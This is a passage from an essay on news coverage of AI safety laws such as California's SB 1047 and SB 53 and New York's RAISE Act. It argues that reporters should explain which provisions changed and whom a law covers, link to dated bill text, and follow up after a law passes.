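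Each argument is right, but about different articles. Contest reporting is useful when it explains why a clause changed. WAMC did this in two sentences on the ban that Hochul dropped from the RAISE Act, whereas Axios reported which way the deal had moved but not what was in it. ITPro's headline on the SB 1047 veto, that big tech could "breathe a sigh of relief", only told readers who had won. A good contest story should tell readers which provision changed, what replaced it and who wanted the change. Such stories need careful evidence, because a concession that follows a donation may have another cause.

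Scorekeeping also has some value before a decision, because a reader who knows that a vote is close or that a governor is undecided can still write to the legislators or the governor. It matters less who won once the governor has signed or vetoed the bill.

Bennett thinks journalists covering a policy contest can reasonably favour officials' views unless the officials' debate leaves out a stable majority of the public or their conduct raises doubts about propriety. In those cases journalists should give more space to polls, opposition groups and outside experts. The first condition is hard to apply to AI laws, because measured support for SB 1047 ranged from 28 to 78 percent depending on the question. The second is easier to apply. For example, an industry group's spending during the governor's negotiations over the RAISE Act was a good reason to look beyond official statements.

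### What reporters could do differently

The easiest improvement is to state whom a law covers. Most reports of SB 53's signing left out the revenue figure, though one short sentence would have included it: "It applies to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue." For SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a careful reporter would add that the model must also exceed a compute threshold.

Reporters can also link to the text, preferably to a dated version, since a bill can change repeatedly, as SB 1047 did. Adding a link is easy, but it helps only the readers who follow it.

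Checking claims takes longer, and Lewis and his colleagues' findings on workload suggest why reporters often don't do it. Legislative staff can help by supplying ready-made information of their own, as a California Assembly committee did with its analysis of SB 1047, though a reporter would still have to compare the analysis with the bill.

Returning to a law after it passes goes against the pattern that Pew found in health coverage. But an editor could assign two follow-up stories now, because the dates are already known. The RAISE Act's main duties begin on 1 January 2027, and California's first summary of AI safety incidents is due the same month.

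There is little evidence that any of this works. Pew, Bennett, Lewis and Zai all studied what journalists publish, not what readers learn from it. In Pew's opinion surveys, the share of Americans who found the health debate hard to understand rose from 63 percent in July 2009 to 69 percent in December, although more than a fifth of the coverage described the plans. The rise suggests that more description may not be enough, but it doesn't show that explanation fails, because the plans kept changing in those months. A newspaper could test this more directly by giving half its readers a report that states the threshold and the other half the same report without it, then asking both groups whether the law covers a two-person startup.
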